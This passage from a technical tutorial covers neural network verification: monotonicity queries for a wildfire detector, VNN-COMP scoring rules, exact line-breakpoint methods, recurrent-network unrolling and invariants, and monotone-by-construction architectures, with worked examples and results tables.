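The pairwise monotonicity query compares $f$ at $s$ and $s + v$, so its margin is zero at $v = 0$ for every $s$, rather than at a single point. Starting at $v = 0.01$ would leave out pairs of intensities less than 0.01 apart, so a tolerance is more practical here.

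Judging by the formulas in Refaeli and colleagues' paper, the wildfire queries used none of these remedies. More than half of the queries still ended in a proof, so the zero margin did not generally prevent proofs. However, some of the counterexamples could be rounding artefacts like the one on the background (3, 3.01). Those with a drop of a few millionths or less are suspect, and an engineer can check them by recomputing both scores in 64-bit arithmetic.

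### Near misses in the 2026 competition

A verification competition has to decide whether to accept a counterexample that works in one program but not in another. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, since a query with no exact solution may have one after the constraints are relaxed. One tool could then prove the property while another returned a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct.

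Such details had already affected the tools' ranking in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, scored the tools in two ways, and NNV and nnenum swapped places between the two.

In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. They then ran the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output also met the forbidden condition exactly, they counted the SAT answer as correct. If the output met the condition only with the allowance of $10^{-4}$, they classed the answer as "correct with tolerance", which still earned full points.

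This rule works poorly for anchored queries. The input $s = 1$ is always in the allowed range, and its score is on the boundary of the forbidden region, up to rounding error. A tool that returned $s = 1$ for every anchored query would therefore earn full points without finding any real drop. A benchmark author could prevent this by lowering the forbidden region by more than $10^{-4}$, which is the same as adding a tolerance.

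Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples very close to the boundary may still change class depending on the details of the computation. Keeping the environment constant makes the verdict reproducible, but the verdict still depends on the software.

### Exact answers along a line

With a single unknown, a ReLU network needs no relaxation, because Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine algorithm can find the breakpoints of the network's score one layer at a time.

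Weighted sums create no breakpoints. A ReLU creates one where its input passes through zero. If this input is $q$ at the start of the segment and $r$ at the end, it reaches zero after the fraction

$$-\frac{q}{r - q}$$

of the segment, provided that this number lies between 0 and 1. On $[1, 2]$, the ReLU that switches at 1.2 receives −0.2 at the start and 0.8 at the end, which gives a fraction of 0.2 and a breakpoint at $s = 1.2$. The ReLU that switches at 1.6 receives −0.6 and 0.4, so its breakpoint is at $s = 1.6$. For the remaining ReLU the fraction is −1, outside the segment.

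The earlier comparison used the scores at these breakpoints and at the ends of the range. Those scores satisfy anchored but not pairwise monotonicity. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that rounding can slightly shift the calculated breakpoints, but that the effect is easy to interpret and, in their experience, small.

For the next layer, the algorithm repeats the calculation inside every piece, because the layer's inputs are still linear there. For example, the toy network's score could feed a second-layer ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(f - 1.1)$, which is positive when the score is above the alarm threshold. The score crosses 1.1 once in each of the three pieces, at $s = 1.1$, 1.45 and 1.66, so this one ReLU adds three breakpoints.

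The number of pieces along a line can therefore multiply from layer to layer. With $l$ layers of $d$ ReLUs, it is at most on the order of $d^l$, or about 10,000 for two layers of 100. A method that works on the whole input space may have to consider up to $2^{dl}$ on/off combinations of the ReLUs, or about $10^{60}$ for the same network. Measured counts along lines are manageable. For three classifiers of small colour photographs, the line from a black image to a test image averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. Networks trained to resist small disturbances had as few as a fifth as many pieces as ordinary ones.

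Max-pooling layers, which the wildfire detector also has, can be slow to process. On very large image classifiers, they took up most of the algorithm's running time, which was over an hour.

### Intensities without an upper limit

The breakpoint method also works if $\alpha$ has no upper limit, because a ReLU network is eventually linear along any ray. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for rays that start at the origin. The network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear within each. Because the regions are convex, a ray passes through each one in at most one unbroken stretch. There are finitely many stretches, so one of them must be infinite, and the ray stays in that region from then on. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated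 Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same property.

The scaled fires $b + \alpha t$ lie on a ray that starts at the background $b$, not at the origin. The result still applies to the combined network $h(s) = f(b + s\,\tilde t)$, because $h$ is itself a ReLU network whose only input is $s$, and increasing $s$ from zero follows a ray from the origin of that input space.

The toy network passed the anchored check up to its last breakpoint. Beyond that point its score rises with slope 1, so the score does not fall below the baseline at any intensity. If the last slope were negative, the score would eventually fall below any threshold, and the detector would miss every fire above a certain strength.

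The last breakpoint may be very far away. For example, a ReLU that receives $0.0001\,s - 1$ switches on only at $s = 10{,}000$. A weight this small may also be mostly rounding error, and if its sign is wrong, the conclusion about very strong fires is wrong too. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem about unbounded inputs does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded.

### From one parameter to four

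The blur query has four unknowns: the fire's horizontal and vertical position, the width of the blur and the intensity. Breakpoints on a line come in order, and each piece has two ends to check. In four dimensions, every ReLU has a boundary surface instead of a breakpoint, and the surfaces cut the box into regions with many corners and neighbours. If a first layer has $n$ ReLUs and there are $k$ unknowns, the number of regions is at most

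$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{k}.$$

For 1,000 ReLUs, this count is 1,001 on a line and about 42 billion in four dimensions. The argument about rays is also no longer convincing, because a four-dimensional box contains infinitely many directions, and the last breakpoint and the final slope can differ in each.

Branch and bound avoids listing all the regions, but the number of cells it needs also grows with the dimension. Suppose the verifier cuts a line into ten equal cells. Each first-layer ReLU switches at one point at most, so it is unstable in at most one cell, and the average cell has at most a tenth of the unstable ReLUs. Cutting each side of a four-dimensional box into ten gives 10,000 cells. If each ReLU's boundary is parallel to a face of the box, it passes through 1,000 of them, so the same reduction to a tenth takes 10,000 cells instead of ten. In practice the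 verifier splits only where its bounds are too loose, which avoids many cells, but the number still grows with the dimension.

PyRAT splits inputs for smaller problems and ReLUs for larger networks. When a verifier splits on ReLUs, the worst case depends on how many are unstable, and that number can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Relusplitter, one of the 2026 benchmarks, makes queries harder by rewriting a network so that stable ReLUs become unstable while every output stays the same.

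The toy network shows how such a rewriting can work. Its term $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ is always on between 1 and 2 and equals $s$, which we can also write as

$$1.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5-s).$$

Both of these ReLUs are unstable on $[1, 2]$. The scores have not changed, but the best bound from the linear relaxation falls from 0.928 to 0.69.

The number of inputs alone does not reliably predict how hard a query is to solve. Ladner and colleagues report robustness tests of image classifiers with 3,072 inputs, in which each pixel value could change by up to 2/255. α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on only 658 of 10,000 queries for one network, and on 1,433 for a wider version. Most queries were solvable, probably because such small changes leave most ReLUs stable. The blur query has only four inputs, but each ranges over its full operational interval.

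The tool settled every intensity query on the wildfire detector but timed out on most of the blur queries. Refaeli and colleagues attribute the difference to the dimension and structure of the property. Their experiment does not separate the two, because the blur query also adds a four-layer surrogate network. The project could measure the effect of dimension alone by keeping the surrogate, fixing the position and blur width, and varying only the intensity. If these queries finish quickly, the number of unknowns is the main problem.

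The same one-parameter queries could help with the timeouts. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest using ExactLine to look for counterexamples before starting a slower, complete verifier. If the surrogate uses ReLUs, an engineer could choose several thousand combinations of position and blur width and check all intensities exactly for each. A missed fire at any of these combinations would be a counterexample, so the complete verifier would not be needed. If the checks found none, the detector could still miss a fire at a position or blur width between those checked.

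## Recurrent networks and long sequences

The output of a fixed-window network does not depend on anything before the window. A recurrent network carries a state from step to step, so a reading can influence the output long after it arrives. Recurrent networks therefore suit slow processes such as wear, but ordinary verifiers cannot process their loop directly. An engineer can remove the loop by copying the network once for every time step, or can prove that a statement about the state stays true from each step to the next.

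### Unrolling the loop

In the simplest recurrent network, the state $h_t$ at time step $t$ depends on the current input and the previous state:

$$h_t = \sigma(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b).$$

The activation $\sigma$ is usually ReLU or tanh. A final weighted sum, called the readout, turns the state into an output. The weights are the same at every step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) illustrates this with the one-number state $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t + h_{t-1})$, which starts at zero. The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give the states 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

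For a sequence of known length, we can write the loop out in full. Three steps of this network give

$$h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_3 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1))\big),$$

an ordinary network that reads three inputs at once. This is called unrolling. With $n$ numbers in the state and $T$ steps, it adds $(T-1)\,n$ nodes, so a state of 100 numbers and a sequence of 300 steps require 29,900 extra nodes. Jacoby and colleagues note that sequences in real applications can have hundreds of steps.

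*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) measures how verification time grows with the number of time steps. Its test case is a simulated Moon lander whose controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the property limits the lander's tilt after a given number of steps. The paper compares an older tool that unrolls the network with two methods that write the states of all time steps directly into a mixed-integer program. One of these two methods also uses bounds to determine in advance which ReLUs are on or off. The times below are for a tilt limit of 6°.

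| Steps | Unrolling | Direct encoding | Direct encoding with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 413.8 s | 25.6 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,648.9 s | 77.7 s | 50.4 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392.0 s | 396.2 s |

The paper reports that the bounds give about a tenfold speedup on longer sequences, but the table shows a speedup of only about 3.5 times at ten steps. Even the fastest method takes several minutes for ten steps, so it is far too slow for sequences of hundreds of steps.

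### One intensity for the whole sequence

The encoding of signal intensity as a single input also works for an unrolled network. If $p_t$ is the target pattern at step $t$ and $b_t$ the background, the linear layer in front computes

$$x_t = b_t + s\,p_t \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T.$$

The pattern may change from step to step, for example to represent a growing fire, while $s$ makes the whole event stronger or weaker. The query still has only one unknown, however long the sequence is. Halving the range of $s$ narrows the input range at every time step, and the breakpoint method for a line still applies if the activations are ReLUs.

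The shared input keeps the steps correlated, as it did for the pixels of a single frame. Consider a network that partly subtracts what it saw before:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - 0.5\,h_{t-1}).$$

On a zero background, with a pattern of 1 at both steps, the states are $h_1 = s$ and $h_2 = 0.5\,s$, so the output after two steps rises from 0.5 to 1 as $s$ goes from 1 to 2. If the verifier varied the two inputs independently between 1 and 2, they could include $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, which give an output of 0. In that sequence, the fire loses half its strength between the steps, so it is not a stronger version of the original.

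### How bounds widen from step to step

A verifier that replaces each step with bounds passes any error on to the next step through the state. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the update

$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1}\big), \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

The true state is always zero, because $x_2 - x_1$ is never larger than $x_1 + x_2$. Interval arithmetic treats the two inner ReLUs as unrelated, so it allows the first to be 1 while the second is 0. The upper bound is therefore 1 after one step, and each later step adds 1 to the previous bound. The method can prove $z \le 2$ after two steps but not after three.

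How fast the error grows depends on the recurrent weight. Suppose each step adds a new error of $c$ and multiplies the inherited error by $w$. After $T$ steps the total is

$$c\,(1 + w + w^2 + \dots + w^{T-1}).$$

For ten steps, this is about $2c$ if $w = 0.5$, $10c$ if $w = 1$ and $113c$ if $w = 1.5$. A network that quickly dampens old information is therefore easier to verify over long sequences than one that amplifies it.

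### Choosing which time steps to split

An error that enters early passes through more steps than one that enters late. Lin and Hong use this to decide which neurons to split in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026). Their method first computes linear bounds for the whole sequence. If these fail to prove the property, it lists the neurons whose input range includes zero and ranks them with SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each value contributes to the output. It keeps the top five and splits them from earliest to latest. After each split, it recomputes the bounds for all later steps.

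Splitting a neuron with a smooth activation such as tanh leaves some relaxation error, unlike splitting a ReLU, and the best place to split depends on the range. A more computationally intensive variant of the method therefore searches for the split that leaves the smallest area between the bounds.

Lin and Hong tested only robustness, meaning that the predicted class had to stay the same under separate small disturbances at each time step. The networks classified handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes and photographs cut into sequences. For each of 50 inputs, Lin and Hong increased the disturbance in increments of 0.001 until the plain bounds failed, then applied the splitting method at that size. The table shows how many proofs splitting recovered for networks with 64 hidden units.

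| Data | Steps | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 8 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Photographs | 12 | 26 | 15 |
| Photographs | 24 | 12 | 11 |
| Photographs | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Pen strokes | 35 | 6 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 40 | 7 | 2 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 3 | 6 |

Splitting helps less on longer sequences because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error. A recovered proof is also a modest gain, since it shows only that the method succeeded at the first disturbance size where the plain bounds failed. For an intensity query, splitting the range of $s$ may help more, because it tightens the bounds at all steps without having to search for the right neuron to split.

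### Invariants in place of unrolling

Jacoby and colleagues avoid the copies by replacing the stored state with an ordinary input $m$ and adding an input for the time step $t$. They then restrict $m$ with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every update. The resulting "snapshot network" is only one node larger than the original.

Their network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t + h_{t-1})$ takes inputs between −3 and 3, and the query is whether its output can reach 16 within five steps. A suitable invariant is $m \le 3(t-1)$, where $m$ is the state stored from the previous step. It holds at $t = 1$, where $m = 0$. If it holds at step $t$, the new state is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, so it also holds at the next step. The output at step five is therefore at most 15, and the query is UNSAT.

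An ordinary verifier can check both the invariant and the final property. If it returns SAT for the snapshot network, the counterexample may use a stored state that satisfies the invariant but never occurs. The method then has to look for a better invariant built from predefined templates. Jacoby and colleagues report that the method ran orders of magnitude faster than unrolling on speaker-recognition networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) lists it among methods for robustness. *Verification of recurrent neural networks for cognitive tasks* combines invariants with other techniques to check networks trained on an experimental task from cognitive science.

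For an intensity query, the invariant should contain $s$. In the network that subtracts half its previous state, a constant fire of strength $s$ between 1 and 2 keeps the state between 0 and 2. With only this information, the verifier must allow $s = 1$ together with a stored state of 2, which gives an output of 0. The invariant

$$0.5\,s \ \le\ h_t \ \le\ s$$

is much better. It holds after the first step, where $h_1 = s$, and the update $s - 0.5\,h_t$ then lies between $0.5\,s$ and $0.75\,s$. The output therefore never falls below 0.5, so with $\tau = 0.5$ we have proved detection preservation for this constant fire and for sequences of any length.

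### Temporal logic for agents with memory

Linear temporal logic expresses requirements about the future with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Hosseini and colleagues apply it to agents whose actions affect their own later inputs, such as the Moon lander. They prove that an algorithm can determine whether a formula holds if the formula has a fixed time limit, but that no algorithm can do so for every formula without one.

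Useful methods still exist for many unlimited formulas. An invariant can prove that a property always holds. To disprove that an event eventually happens, the verifier can look for a path that returns to an earlier state without the event occurring, because the agent could repeat that loop forever.

In one experiment, the tool proved that a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units would keep a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely, and it found violations for a controller with a single layer of 16. The other experiments tested whether a pendulum eventually reaches an upright position, whether the lander's tilt stays within a limit, and whether a moving agent reaches a landmark repeatedly, or reaches it and stays there. None of these properties is robustness or monotonicity. The proofs use piecewise linear approximations of the physics, so they apply to the original simulation only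 as far as the approximations are accurate.

Alarm persistence fits this logic well because it concerns successive steps of a single run. Monotonicity compares two runs, but the framework allows several agents, so an engineer could work around this by running the same network as two agents and having the environment give one the weaker signal and the other the stronger. The formula would then require that the output for the stronger signal always be at least as high as the output for the weaker one.

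### A proof of monotonicity for every length

An invariant for monotonicity has to relate the states of two runs. Suppose both runs start from the same state and use the update $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, and their inputs satisfy $x_t \le x'_t$ at every step. The invariant is that $h_t \le h'_t$ in every entry.

Suppose $F$ is non-decreasing in both the state and the input. If the invariant holds at step $t-1$, then

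$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t) \ \le\ F(h'_{t-1}, x_t) \ \le\ F(h'_{t-1}, x'_t) = h'_t.$$

The first inequality holds because $F$ is non-decreasing in the state, and the second because $F$ is non-decreasing in the input. The invariant holds at the start, where the states are equal, so by induction it holds after every step. If the readout is also non-decreasing in the state, then for sequences of any length, the stronger signal never produces a lower output than the weaker one. For a life estimator, the readout must be non-increasing instead.

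For planted fires, this gives pairwise monotonicity on every background and for every nonnegative pattern, because $b_t + s\,p_t$ never falls as $s$ rises. The same argument covers monotonicity over time if the signal never falls and the network starts in its lowest state, because we can compare the sequence with itself one step later.

A simple update satisfies the condition if its activation is non-decreasing and its weights are non-negative, which developers can enforce in training. For an update with several layers, a verifier can check the condition with a two-copy network that contains only one time step, so the size of the query does not depend on the length of the sequence.

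The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The network $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - 0.5\,h_{t-1})$ violates it, yet its output after two steps rises with the strength $s$ of a constant fire. Monotonicity fails if the fire appears only in the first step and the second input is a background value of 1. The output is then $1 - 0.5\,s$, which falls from 0.5 to 0 as $s$ goes from 1 to 2.

The condition is stricter than some applications need. If the signal appears only in the last time step, as in the wildfire detector's window, both runs have the same state until then. Only the last update has to be non-decreasing in its input, so the network may still subtract earlier frames to detect a change.

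### Why gates can break the condition

Many recurrent networks use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much information passes through. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has three of them:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell state $c_{t-1}$ remains, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of a new candidate value $g_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ scales the result. Each gate is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the current input and the previous output, and the candidate is the tanh of another such sum.

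A product of two rising quantities can fall if one of them is negative. For example, suppose a single cell starts from zero, the weights from the input to each gate and to the candidate are 1, and all other weights and constants are zero. Its first step gives these values.

| Input | Input and output gates | Candidate | Cell state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | −0.964 | −0.115 | −0.014 |
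| −1 | 0.269 | −0.762 | −0.205 | −0.054 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No weight is negative, but the output falls when the input rises from −2 to −1. The candidate becomes less negative, but the input gate more than doubles, so their product becomes more negative. Negative inputs are common because developers often shift sensor readings to an average of zero. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) did this with turbofan data in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*.

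For an LSTM, the engineer can restore the condition by keeping everything the gates multiply non-negative. If the inputs, the weights, the candidate's bias and the starting state are all non-negative, the candidate and the cell state stay non-negative. Every product then has two non-negative factors that do not fall as the signal rises, so the proof by induction works again.

This remedy does not work for the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which mixes the old state with the candidate:

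$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,g_t.$$

Suppose the old state is 0.8, and a higher input raises the gate $z_t$ from 0.2 to 0.8 and the candidate from 0.1 to 0.2. The new state then falls from 0.66 to 0.32, because the higher input makes the unit replace more of the old state with the smaller candidate.

Gates also make bounds looser, since the verifier has to relax the products as well as the activations. In another robustness experiment, on an LSTM with eight hidden units, Lin and Hong's method recovered 38 of 49 failed proofs for two-step sequences but only 15 of 50 for seven-step sequences.

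### Estimating how often violations occur

A check over all possible hidden states may fail only because of states that no input sequence can produce. Marzari and Marchesini estimate which states are realistic instead of calculating them exactly. They record the hidden states from an agent's training and use them to train a classifier that separates realistic states from unrealistic ones. Their method then generates random states, discards those the classifier rejects, and measures how often the rest lead to an unwanted action.

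They tested it on GRU controllers that had to avoid collisions on a grid or push a box together. They did not test it on robustness or monotonicity. On a 4 × 4 grid, where they could determine the plausible states exactly, a slower reference method found violations in 1.44% of them. Sampling with the classifier gave 1.42%, while sampling without it gave 23.87%, because most random states could never occur. On an 8 × 8 grid, the estimate was 13.37%, with a stated error of at most 1.05 percentage points at 99% confidence. Once the classifier was trained, the estimate took about 0.02 seconds, compared with 1,050 seconds for the reference method.

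The same approach could estimate how often a stronger signal lowers a recurrent network's output. The estimate would not be a proof, and it would depend on how well the training data covered the states that occur in use. It would also weight all plausible states equally, like the percentage in the braking-distance analysis.

Rare violations require many samples. To keep the sampling error below $\epsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$, the method needs at least

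$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

plausible states. For an error of 0.1 percentage points at 99% confidence, this is about 2.6 million, and errors in the classifier come on top. Marzari and Marchesini also limit their method to discrete inputs and states of the environment, so continuous sensor readings would need an extension.

### Sensor series of variable length

Like recurrent networks, convolutional networks can accept series of different lengths. They slide the same filters along the series and can produce an estimate for every time step. Pal and colleagues verified the robustness of two such networks, one that estimates a battery's charge and one that estimates a turbofan engine's remaining life. They used star sets, which are like PyRAT's zonotopes but also allow linear constraints on the shared variables. *Reachability-Based Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*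 (Pal, 2024) extended NNV, the tool used in that work, to verify the robustness of LSTMs.

The main experiments tested robustness to sensor noise on 100 consecutive series of 30 time steps each. For the battery network, when the noise affected one sensor channel, the estimate stayed within 5% of the true charge in every case, even at the highest noise level, 10%. When it affected all five channels, all cases passed at 1% noise but none did at 2.5%. Verifying robustness to noise at all 30 time steps of one channel took 21 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for noise at the last step alone. For the turbofan, Pal and colleagues did not test noise in all channels at all time steps because the computation was too slow.

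At most 13% of the turbofan cases passed. According to the paper, this network did not track the true remaining life well, so many estimates were probably outside the permitted range of ±10 even without noise.

Pal and colleagues also checked monotonicity for the turbofan, but their check does not prove the property. They computed bounds on the estimated life at successive time steps and fitted a straight line to them. A falling line shows only a downward trend. For example, the line fitted to the estimates 100, 80, 90 and 60 falls by 11 per step, although the estimate rises from 80 to 90. A proof would need the overlapping-window query for monotonicity over time, with a separate query for each length of series.

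## Building monotonicity into the network

A developer can give a network a structure that makes monotonicity violations impossible, rather than checking for them after training. A developer can also train an ordinary network with a penalty for violations, which usually makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out.

### Non-negative weights

The oldest construction makes every weight zero or positive and every activation non-decreasing. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) traces it to work from 1993. The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose $x \le x'$ in every entry, and a layer has weights $W$ and constants $b$. Then

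$$(Wx' + b) - (Wx + b) = W(x' - x) \ \ge\ 0,$$

because every entry on the right is a sum of products of non-negative numbers. A non-decreasing activation keeps this order, so the next layer also receives ordered inputs. By the last layer we have $f(x) \le f(x')$.

During training, the network can use $|w|$ in place of each weight $w$, so the optimiser can set $w$ to any number. Some inputs can also be allowed to lower the score. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, mark each input with 1, −1 or 0. An input's first-layer weights are non-negative if it is marked 1, zero or negative if it is marked −1, and of any sign if it is marked 0. All later weights are non-negative.

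For ReLU networks, this guarantee still holds when the deployed program rounds its arithmetic, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. The program must always add and multiply in the same sequence.

*Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) notes that non-negative weights are sufficient but not necessary for monotonicity. The earlier example $h(d) = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(d-1)$ never decreases despite its negative weight.

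### The limit with ReLU alone

A ReLU network with non-negative weights is also convex, so its slope along any straight line never decreases. A single ReLU is convex, and so is any sum of convex functions with non-negative weights. Applying a ReLU to a convex function gives another convex function, because the ReLU is convex and non-decreasing, so every layer preserves convexity. Such a network cannot compute $h$, whose slope drops from 1 to 0.5.

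Convexity is a serious restriction for a detector. Suppose a sensor defect can light up one of two neighbouring pixels, giving $(2, 0)$ or $(0, 2)$, while a fire lights up both and gives $(1, 1)$. The fire is the average of the two defects, and a convex function scores the average of two inputs no higher than the average of their scores, so if both defects score 0, the fire cannot score above 0.

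Runje and Shankaranarayana illustrate the limit with $x^3$ between −1 and 1. The curve bends downwards on the left half and upwards on the right. Increasing the constrained network from 2 to 32 ReLUs barely improved its fit.

### Architectures that lift the limit

Bounded activations such as the sigmoid avoid convexity, but networks that combine them with non-negative weights are hard to train. Another solution is to add the reflected ReLU, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = \min(z, 0)$, which is non-decreasing and bends the other way. The score

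$$f(p, q) = 1 + \min(p-1,\,0) + \min(q-1,\,0)$$

is 0 for both defects and 1 for the fire. Each pixel's contribution stops growing at 1, so one very bright pixel cannot make up for a dark neighbour.

Runje and Shankaranarayana divide each layer's neurons among the ReLU, its reflection and a function that clips values to the range from −1 to 1. They prove that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded region, with at most as many layers as there are inputs. For the wildfire detector this would be 1,250 layers, although their own experiments needed far fewer than the bound allows.

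Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, reduce the bound to four layers for any number of inputs. The activations only have to alternate between one that levels off on the left, like the ReLU, and one that levels off on the right, like its reflection. They also show that ordinary ReLUs are enough if all weights are zero or negative and the number of layers is even. The score above is an example, because it equals

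$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-q).$$

Each layer reverses the order of its inputs, and the second reversal cancels the first.

Networks with constrained weights are sensitive to their starting values, so Sartor and colleagues propose a layer without the constraint. It splits the trained weights into a positive part $W^+$ and a negative part $W^-$ and computes

$$W^+\sigma(x) + W^-\sigma(-x) + b.$$

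The second term also rises with $x$, because $\sigma(-x)$ falls and $W^-$ reverses the direction.

Sartor and colleagues compare methods on public datasets, including COMPAS, fuel consumption of cars (Auto MPG) and heart disease:

| Method | COMPAS, accuracy | Auto MPG, squared error | Heart disease, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3% | 10.31 | 89% |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | 69.2% | 8.37 | 89% |
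| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 7.34 | 94% |

The gains are clear on the two smaller problems and negligible on COMPAS. Runje and Shankaranarayana averaged only the best five of ten runs, which makes their results look better. These datasets have between two and four monotone inputs, so they are weak evidence about a detector with hundreds. Runje and Shankaranarayana say the same constraint extends easily to convolutional layers, but they leave this to future work.

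### Mixed-monotone networks

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, use monotone networks as components of a network that need not be monotone. Their network is a difference, $\Phi = \Phi_+ - \Phi_-$, of two monotone subnetworks. For inputs between a lower corner $l$ and an upper corner $u$, its output lies between

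$$\Phi_+(l) - \Phi_-(u) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi_+(u) - \Phi_-(l).$$

Running both subnetworks at the two corners is therefore enough to bound the output over the whole box.

The toy network on the background (3, 3) already has this form, with $\Phi_+(s) = s + 1.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.6)$ and $\Phi_-(s) = 1.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.2)$. On $[1, 2]$ the lower bound is $1 - 1.12 = -0.12$, the same loose value that interval arithmetic gave. Fingerhut and colleagues acknowledge that interval arithmetic always gives the same bounds for their architecture. However, their method computes the bounds faster, and adding the width of the bounds to the training loss can tighten them.

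Bounds can differ even between networks that compute the same function. The function $1 - |x - 1|$ takes values from 0 to 1 on $[0, 2]$. Writing it as $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ gives bounds of −2 and 2, while writing it as $\min(x, 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ gives −1 and 1. No other difference of monotone functions gives narrower bounds, because their width is at least the function's total rise plus its total fall, which is 2 here.

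The eight-layer networks gave these results in a test on a function of one variable. The width is relative to the range of outputs found by sampling. α-CROWN is the optimised linear bounding method that α,β-CROWN builds on.

| Method | Relative width of bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 1.05 | 0.21 ms |
| CROWN | 1.26 | 53.8 ms |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 4,330 ms |

The advantage depends on depth. In another test, two-layer networks of this kind had bounds 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range, while zonotopes applied to a baseline network gave bounds 1.08 times as wide. The accuracy score $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, differed from that of unconstrained networks by at most 0.011. All the tests used small regression problems.

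This design suits detection preservation, where the lower bound has to reach $\tau$, better than anchored monotonicity, where it has to reach the baseline score. On a stretch from 1 to $u$, the lower bound is $\Phi_+(1) - \Phi_-(u)$, while the baseline score is $\Phi_+(1) - \Phi_-(1)$. The bound reaches the baseline score only if $\Phi_-$ is flat on the stretch. In the toy network, $\Phi_-$ is flat up to 1.2, but if it starts rising at the baseline, splitting cannot complete the proof.

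### Penalties during training

A monotonicity penalty adds the violations on the training data to the error that training minimises. For a life estimator $R$, a common penalty is

$$\lambda \cdot \text{average of } \max\big(0,\ R(W_{t+1}) - R(W_t)\big)^2,$$

where the weight $\lambda$ determines how much a rise in the estimate costs. Even a penalty of zero would show only that the estimate never rose on the training examples. Usually some violations remain, because training trades them against accuracy.

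Fu, Huh and Liu (2024) measured this trade-off on simulated turbofan engines in *Degradation Modeling and Prognostic Analysis Under Unknown Failure Modes*. Their estimator uses LSTMs on windows of 60 cycles. Their penalty pushes the estimate's change per cycle into a band around a negative target, so it also discourages estimates that fall too fast.

| Penalty weight | Root-mean-square error (cycles) | Steps on which the estimate fell |
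|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.1 | 59.9% |
| 0.1 | 54.2 | 71.8% |
| 0.5 | 54.7 | 78.6% |
| 1 | 55.9 | 81.2% |
| 2 | 59.5 | 84.2% |
| 4 | 60.8 | 88.4% |

Fu and colleagues recommend a penalty weight of about 0.5, which raises the error by 7%. They report a 35.5% increase in falling steps, but their figures give 31%. At this weight the estimate still does not fall on more than a fifth of the steps, and at the highest weight on about one in nine. Some of these steps may be flat, which temporal monotonicity allows, so the share of real violations could be lower. Accuracy fell mainly for engines with more than 250 cycles left. Closer to failure, where maintenance decisions are more urgent, the penalised models were more accurate.

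*Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Remaining Useful Life Prediction Based on Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Vidal and Pozo, 2026) applies the squared penalty with $\lambda = 1$ to a Transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of a sequence to combine. Its inputs are the last eight values of a health index and the time since the first fault alarm. On a scale where a full life is 1, the penalty reduced the average error from 0.1428 to 0.1387. The error fell on six of the eleven test bearings and rose on five, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

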